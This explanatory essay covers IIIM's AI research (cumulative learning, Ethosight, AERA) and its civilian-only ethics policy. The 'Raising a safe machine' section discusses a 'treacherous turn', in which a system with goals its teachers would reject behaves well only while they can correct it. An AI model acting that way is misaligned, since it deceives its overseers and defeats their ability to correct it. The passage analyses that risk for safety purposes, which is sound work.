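The actor-critic's trouble with the reversed controls is a small example of what AI researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old. In *Cumulative Learning* (2019), Thórisson, Bieger, Li and Wang defined the alternative, cumulative learning, and wrote that researchers had demonstrated relatively few examples of it. In Thórisson's summary, a cumulative learner uses what it already knows efficiently as it learns, and extends its knowledge and abilities step by step without damaging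 existing skills.

In 2023 IIIM announced that a system called Ethosight was "possibly the first of its kind" to demonstrate cumulative learning. Cisco had built it with IIIM and other collaborators, after three years of part-funding the institute's research. Ethosight analyses video for events such as a child playing near a hot stove. (It could also watch people in general, which is the kind of use that the privacy clause in IIIM's ethics policy concerns.)

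*Ethosight* (Latapie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. The user names the events of interest in ordinary words, and the system adds related terms from databases such as WordNet. An existing neural network, ImageBind, converts pictures and words into points in the same mathematical space. The closer a word's point is to a picture's, the better the word fits the picture. An optional reasoning program can then suggest better words and repeat the comparison. IIIM presumably meant this loop when it said that the analysis improves the longer the system looks.

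The main test used a public collection of crime videos with 14 classes, 13 for kinds of abnormal event and one for normal events. In 167 predictions, Ethosight's first choice was right 25.15% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The right answer was among its first five choices 52.10% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing. The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.81% with a recall of 100%. If those figures are for telling abnormal events from normal ones, a system that called all 167 cases abnormal would get the same result if 155 of them were abnormal.

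Showing cumulative learning would have required teaching Ethosight one thing, then another, and checking that it had kept the first and used it. The experimenters report no such test. Latapie and colleagues say the system can learn cumulatively, but they also list cumulative learning first among their future work. The paper therefore does not support IIIM's claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Thórisson's profile at Reykjavik University, where he says that AERA demonstrates cumulative learning, unless IIIM meant only that Ethosight was the first vision system to do so.

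### Raising a safe machine

Designers cannot know in advance everything that such a learner will come to believe, so they need another reason to trust it. In two papers listed in OpenAERA's *Publications*, Thórisson and his collaborators looked for that reason in education. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that no one can prove a general intelligence safe beforehand, because its behaviour will depend on its experience as well as its design. They added that it will start out like a baby, knowing little and able to do little harm, which gives people time to bring it up well.

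Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber developed the idea, which they called experience-based AI, in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). The system improves itself gradually through experience, as AERA does, and its teachers control its growth by choosing what to teach it and testing its understanding. By contrast, Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine was to accept a change only after proving it useful.

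Education has an advantage over proof because people can do it with the systems they are able to build. Teachers can also find mistakes while these still do little harm. The strongest objection is that good behaviour in a weak system may not last once the system is strong. A system with goals its teachers would reject has a reason to behave well for as long as they can correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

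The problem can arise without deceit, as the chess pupil shows. While the pupil is a beginner, wanting to capture pieces and wanting to win lead to much the same moves, so the tutor sees steady progress. The difference becomes obvious only when the pupil is good enough to win at will but keeps capturing pieces instead. No amount of testing at the beginner's level would reliably reveal this, because the two goals hardly ever conflict at that level.

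AERA's design partly addresses this problem because its goals and models are readable. Teachers could look for the wrong goal directly instead of waiting for bad behaviour, though they would have to search a system with perhaps hundreds of thousands of small parts. S1 had so few ways to do harm that its good behaviour is hardly evidence either way.

### NARS and the AGI conferences

Most of this work appeared at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the main meeting of a small field that developed separately from mainstream machine learning. Thórisson's group has taken part regularly since 2009. According to Thórisson, its papers on attention and on machines with limited resources both won the conference's Kurzweil Prize. IIIM reported that he gave three talks at the 2016 conference and helped to organise a workshop there on environments and evaluations for AGI.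 The conference was held in Reykjavík on 10–13 August 2025, according to dblp's bibliography of the proceedings, *18th AGI 2025*.

The group's closest intellectual partner is Wang. His system, NARS, is built on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or computing power, so it draws uncertain conclusions from whatever evidence it has and revises them later. AERA is built on the same assumption, but it builds its knowledge from models of cause and effect that include exact times, while NARS uses a logic of how concepts relate. In 2014, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argued that AI and cognitive science had almost abandoned their original subject, intelligence. Wang also co-wrote the papers on cumulative learning, Safe Baby AGI and Ethosight, and Thórisson spoke at the NARS workshops of 2020 and 2021.

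*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), a survey for the Reykjavík proceedings, presents AERA, NARS and Hyperon as recent architectures meant to be generally intelligent. Hyperon is a modular system that combines logic with neural networks. Bennett thinks such hybrids can be more efficient and easier to interpret, but warns that they may be ad hoc without good theory.

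Little new work on AERA has appeared in public. OpenAERA's list of publications stops at 2023. Thórisson's paper with Chloe Schaff in the second volume of the 2025 proceedings sets out requirements for machines that could do the conceptual part of engineering design. No experiment as ambitious as the S1 interviews appears to have followed them.

### The Nordic AI report

By February 2025 IIIM had published *Better Machine Intelligence: A Vision for Nordic AI Leadership*, which turns the group's scientific criticisms into advice for governments. In *New IIIM Report*, Thórisson summarises its argument that today's AI, built on neural networks and reinforcement learning, threatens democracy and national sovereignty because it is opaque and therefore hard to govern. The report advises countries with little data, such as the Nordics and Baltics, to move away from this kind of AI as far as possible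 and develop transparent AI that learns from small amounts of data. Thórisson also writes that current AI cannot yet replace a large share of workers, because "most tasks cannot be performed by statistical information alone".

Recent results count against Thórisson's claim about ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The tasks have checkable answers and are largely in software, which is only one kind of work, and succeeding half the time is not enough to replace a worker. But the tasks are long and have many dependent steps, so a purely statistical method should fail at them if Thórisson were right. He cannot easily reply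 that the new models are more than statistics, because his own description of contemporary AI includes reinforcement learning and combinations with ordinary software.

His point about opacity is much stronger, and it does not depend on how capable the models are. A network that completes a week's programming is no easier to interpret than one that fails. Bennett, who has no stake in AERA, also describes methods of this type as hard to interpret. But the institute has not shown that its alternative stays transparent at a useful size. Each AERA model is readable, but a regulator would need to understand what a great many of them do together. Ethosight, the most prominent recent system associated with IIIM, relies on a neural network for vision.

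Bennett agrees that current methods need far too many examples and considers this one of the field's main bottlenecks. It is less clear that this puts a small country at a disadvantage. Ethosight needed no training videos from its users because others had already trained ImageBind, and a Nordic company can also build on an existing large model. The company would then depend on the model's maker, which is a fair concern about sovereignty. S1 learned from very little data, but it learned only one kind of interview.

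## The 2015 policy against military funding and its 2025 revision

Thórisson's warning to the Nordic governments was partly about who controls AI. IIIM had addressed that question ten years earlier in its Ethics Policy for Peaceful R&D, which covered whose money it would take and whom it would work with. IIIM announced the policy in a press release on 31 August 2015 and said that every employee and board member supported it (IIIM, 2015).

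### From a software licence to a policy

The policy had a forerunner in the CADIA Clause, a paragraph that Thórisson wrote with Brent Britton and that anyone can add to a software licence. According to IIIM's August 2015 newsletter (IIIM, 2015), the clause relies on ordinary copyright law and forbids users to apply the software to military purposes or unethical activities. The policy restricts what IIIM itself takes on rather than what other people do with finished software.

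In the summer of 2013 the institute hired Thorbjörn Kristjánsson, a philosophy student at Aarhus University, to study the risks of present and future AI. According to an IIIM newsletter (IIIM, 2014), his study concentrated on military uses and also covered surveillance, data mining and cyberwarfare. He and Thórisson wrote it up as a technical report, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The institute used the study as background for a planned "Ethics Policy Regarding Funding Sources", which it expected to adopt in 2014, but the text took a year longer than planned. In a 2014 post, IIIM said it was aiming to be the first AI research institute with such a policy.

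In his essay in the August 2015 newsletter, Thórisson distinguished two disaster scenarios. In the first, a machine acquires a will of its own and enslaves or kills people. He dismissed this as science fiction because it assumes things about the motives and construction of future machines that nobody could yet know. In the second, which he found much more plausible, people use AI against other people. His example was spying. During the Cold War, governments recruited hundreds of thousands of citizens to inform on their neighbours, and he thought a few PCs with AI software could soon do the same work. In a statement that September, IIIM (2015) pointed to the US Patriot Act and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency.

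He was just as dismissive of a machine takeover when he spoke to Allan in 2015. He called AI "an advanced power tool" and said no mainstream laboratory knew how to build a machine autonomous enough to decide one day that it liked yo-yos. The power tool comparison is much less convincing now that public models can finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day. He acknowledged that a takeover would require self-programming systems, which his own group was developing, but said this work was at a very early stage.

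In a later interview with The Reykjavík Grapevine, *The Rise Of The Machines* (2016), he argued that his group's machines would be safer than ordinary AI because they can judge how reliable their own knowledge is. If a car with this ability came to a stop sign full of bullet holes, it would detect that its reading of the sign was uncertain and choose the safest manoeuvre. The policy has no clause on this kind of safety. Its prohibitions concern what people intend to do with AI, so they do not cover a system that hurts someone by accident or by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

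### The clauses and the 5-15 rule

The policy has two main clauses, the second with three sub-clauses:

- Clause 1 states IIIM's aim, which is to advance scientific understanding and enable its use for the benefit of humankind.
- Clause 2 rules out any project or activity intended to injure people or cause them severe emotional distress (2a), to invade their privacy or violate their human rights (2b), to serve unlawful activities (2c), or to commit or prepare for violence or war (2d).
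- Clause 2.1 rules out projects where there is "any reasonable evidence" of such activities, whether IIIM works alone or with others.
- Clause 2.2 rules out military funding, meaning funds "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda" or for preparing or committing an act of war.
- Clause 2.3 rules out partners whose existence or operation military funding explicitly sponsors, "in part or in whole", and partners under the control of military authorities. For civilian institutions with a history of military-funded projects, it sets the 5-15 rule: IIIM will not work with them if such funds sponsored 15% or more of their projects in the past five years.

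Suppose a university carried out 40 projects in the past five years. If the military funded 5 of them (12.5%), IIIM may work with the university. If the military funded 6 (15%), IIIM may not.

The first half of clause 2.3, read alone, might exclude the university even at 5 projects, since military money would be paying for part of its operation. The 5-15 rule therefore makes sense only as an exception for civilian institutions. Journalists missed this exception, and Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) reported that IIIM would refuse any organisation "even partially funded by military means within the last five years". The error came from IIIM's own press release, which used nearly the same words.

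The rule counts projects regardless of their funding. A university with one enormous military contract and 39 small civilian ones would pass, at 2.5%, while a laboratory with one military project out of six would fail, at 16.7%. IIIM doesn't say whether to count the projects of a whole university or only those of the department it wants to work with, which could decide the result.

The definition of military funding in clause 2.2 has a similar gap. It depends on the declared purpose of the money, not on who pays it, so a defence ministry's grant for basic research might be acceptable if nobody had stated a military aim, though such grants often do have one. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) describes an analysis by Widder and colleagues of the Pentagon's calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Some calls for "basic" research listed training students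 "for the defense workforce" among their criteria. Widder and colleagues concluded that the label gives scientists moral cover while still enlisting them in military plans. IIIM could reasonably reject a grant on those terms, but it would have to read the call closely to find them.

### What changed in 2025

IIIM updated the policy on 6 April 2025 and now calls it the Civilian A.I. Policy. Only the introduction and preamble changed. The numbered clauses in IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy* are word for word the same as those in its *Civilian AI Policy* (2015).

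| Subject | 2015 text | 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of AI | Google's search engine, Siri, Watson | ChatGPT, AlphaFold, humanoid robots |
| Government spying | Names Snowden and the National Security Agency | Refers to "extremely brave individuals" and to governments in general |
| Military share of AI research | "A large portion" of the most advanced research | "A significant portion" of basic research; civilian applied research "has increased greatly" |
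| IIIM's place | No other laboratory known to have such a policy | First of its kind as far as IIIM knows, and "may still hold a unique place" |

The concession that civilian research has grown was overdue, since companies such as OpenAI and Google had become the most visible developers of AI. Neither version gives a figure for the military share. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite one for the United States: from 2022 to 2023, the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, or 95% of all federal AI funding. This supports IIIM's complaint about an imbalance in American public funding, but it excludes companies' own spending.

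The update was not thorough. The introduction still calls the policy "brand new" and says that Japan is relaxing its limits on military research at universities, citing a newspaper article from March 2015. Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly that year. But in 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its refusal to do military research, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025).

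### The claim to be first

In its press release, IIIM called its policy "the first research policy that repudiates development of technologies intended for military operations". IIIM quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who made a narrower claim. He wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that IIIM was the first AI research and development group to reject such work.

The broad claim is wrong, because other institutions made similar commitments decades earlier. More than 70 German universities and research institutes now have a civil clause, a commitment to do only civilian research. Altmann and colleagues trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, where the occupying powers banned military research because the university had helped develop the V2 rocket. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe followed in 1956. The Science Council of Japan first pledged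 in 1950 never to take part in research for war. IIIM knew about Japan's example and praises it in the introduction to its policy.

The University of Bremen's clause is the most similar to IIIM's. In May 1986 the university rejected all participation in research that may serve military purposes, and its *Civilian Clause Confirmed* records that it upheld this position in 1991 and 2012. Because the clause applies to the whole university, it covers any AI research done there.

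A year before IIIM's announcement, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics also took a public stand in an open letter of 13 August 2014, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its pledge was much narrower than IIIM's policy, which also rules out military clients. According to McLeod, in *Clearpath Robotics vows ‘No killer robots’*, the company kept its military clients and refused only to make armed robots that leave humans out of the decision.

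IIIM may therefore have been the first specialised AI laboratory to refuse all military work and money. The most original part of its policy is probably the 5-15 rule for partners, which takes into account their work on projects unrelated to IIIM. The Berlin and Bremen clauses, by contrast, govern a university's own research.

### How far the policy reaches

When Thórisson introduced the policy, he wrote that "the details of execution remain to be fleshed out". The 2025 text still lacks them. It names nobody to check projects or count a partner's military contracts, and it provides no way to appeal or report a breach. Outsiders cannot tell how the institute decides, though with perhaps ten employees it may manage by talking things over.

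Some German universities have gone further. At the Technical University of Berlin, anyone applying for a research project is supposed to declare that it serves no military purpose, according to a collection of civil clauses, Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*. The university also refuses to employ staff with outside funding for military projects. The University of Bremen's rector ordered a search for military projects from the previous ten years, according to the university's *University Rector Wilfried Müller Unequivocal on Civilian Clause*. But in November 2013, news broke that the Pentagon had funded research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses, according to Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten*.

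A harder problem is the word "intended" in clause 2, because much research is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The system that finds lost hikers by their phones is an example. IIIM designed its algorithms for rescue, so the work complies with the policy, but a helicopter crew could also use the system to find someone who is hiding. Clause 2.1 helps a little because it requires evidence and not only good intentions. If a partner's plans showed a military use, IIIM would have to withdraw, but it could do nothing about a use that someone thought of later.

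The same applies to publications. AERA's code is on GitHub, where anyone can copy it, and the policy binds only IIIM. A licence with the CADIA Clause would give the copyright holder grounds to object to military use, but only if the holder found out about it. Copyright also doesn't protect the ideas in a scientific paper.

The policy does not exclude police work. IIIM was developing software for Icelandic patrol officers in the year it adopted the policy, and Thórisson discussed both in the same interview with Allan. The police are a civilian body, so the relevant tests are privacy, human rights and legality. Whether the software met them would depend on what data it collected and who could see that data. Public descriptions of the project omit these details and contain no evidence of a breach. Civil Software Licenses, a set of licences similar in purpose to the CADIA Clause, are stricter.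 They bar use by any entity "legally authorized to initiate force against persons", which would presumably include the police.

Cisco helped pay for IIIM's research and built Ethosight with it. Applying the 5-15 rule to a company that large would require listing its projects over five years and deciding whether selling standard network equipment to an army counts as a military-funded project. IIIM does not explain how it would treat such sales, and it does not appear to have published a project count for Cisco or any other partner. This missing information does not show that IIIM broke its rule.

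### The case for military money

Governments have put increasing pressure on such policies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Altmann and colleagues, who defend civil clauses, report that the European Commission called in January 2024 for more research with both civilian and military uses. Two months later, the German research ministry proposed funding incentives for civilian and military institutes to cooperate. Bavaria passed a law that year pushing its universities to cooperate with the army and forbidding civil clauses. Klaus Kappen, technology chief of the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, told The Japan Times (2025) that the civil clause was "a relic of the past" and that universities that dropped it would help protect society's values.

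Kappen has a commercial interest, but his argument is serious. If democracies need armies, those armies need good technology, and researchers who refuse to help leave the work to others who may be less careful. The argument is especially strong in Iceland, which has no army but belongs to NATO and relies on its allies' forces. Thórisson presented the lack of an army as a reason the policy suited Iceland. A critic could reply that Icelanders benefit from military research while leaving other countries to do it.

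Thórisson gave Allan two reasons for refusing military funding. First, IIIM exists to strengthen industry and depends on public funds, which he saw no reason to use for technologies "whose main purpose is to kill". Second, he said military money pays for most AI research elsewhere and somebody should counterbalance it. The policy's preamble adds that military research can fuel an arms race and that reducing the imbalance may make conflict less likely.

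The first reason is much stronger because it holds whatever anyone else does. A small institute cannot work on everything, and helping hikers and amputees is a good choice. The arms-race argument works only if many laboratories join in, preferably on both sides of a conflict, and IIIM has not explained what should happen if only one side does. Altmann and colleagues offer a different defence, which suits an institute that publishes its code. They argue that civilian research can stay open to scientists from every country, while military research brings secrecy.

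At the AI Festival in 2015, Thórisson argued that other AI laboratories should adopt the policy or something similar, according to IIIM's *Why an AI Lab Needs an Ethics Policy*. He told Allan that people who had already thought about the issue were enthusiastic, but that the rest of the field hardly responded in the first weeks. No institution is known to have followed IIIM's example since. Altmann and colleagues' country-by-country overview of military and civilian research, compiled ten years later, has no entry for Iceland. Germany has gained new civil clauses, such as the one at the Academy of Media Arts Cologne in 2024, but these belong to a tradition much older than IIIM's policy.

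IIIM does not appear to have named any project, grant or partner it turned down because of the policy. Robohub praised IIIM for rejecting "billions of dollars of contracts", but there is no sign that anyone had offered it a military contract. The policy may not have cost IIIM any money, or it may have discouraged offers.

### Google, Anthropic and limits on use

Large AI companies have usually accepted government customers and tried to limit how those customers use the technology. In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone images, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. In the 2026 essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes trying to stop the company from signing a military AI deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Nearly everyone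 the employee asked to act declined.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Tech Policy Press's *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* quotes draft rules that would require suppliers to license their AI for "any lawful Government purpose". A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a court in California had found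 that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A supplier that wants to limit how a customer uses its product needs the customer's agreement or a court willing to protect it when it insists. IIIM needs neither because it refuses military customers. Refusing is far easier for an institute with no product that an army is known to want. The board could still abandon the policy, as Google abandoned its pledge, but it kept every clause when it revised the text in 2025, two months after Google's decision.
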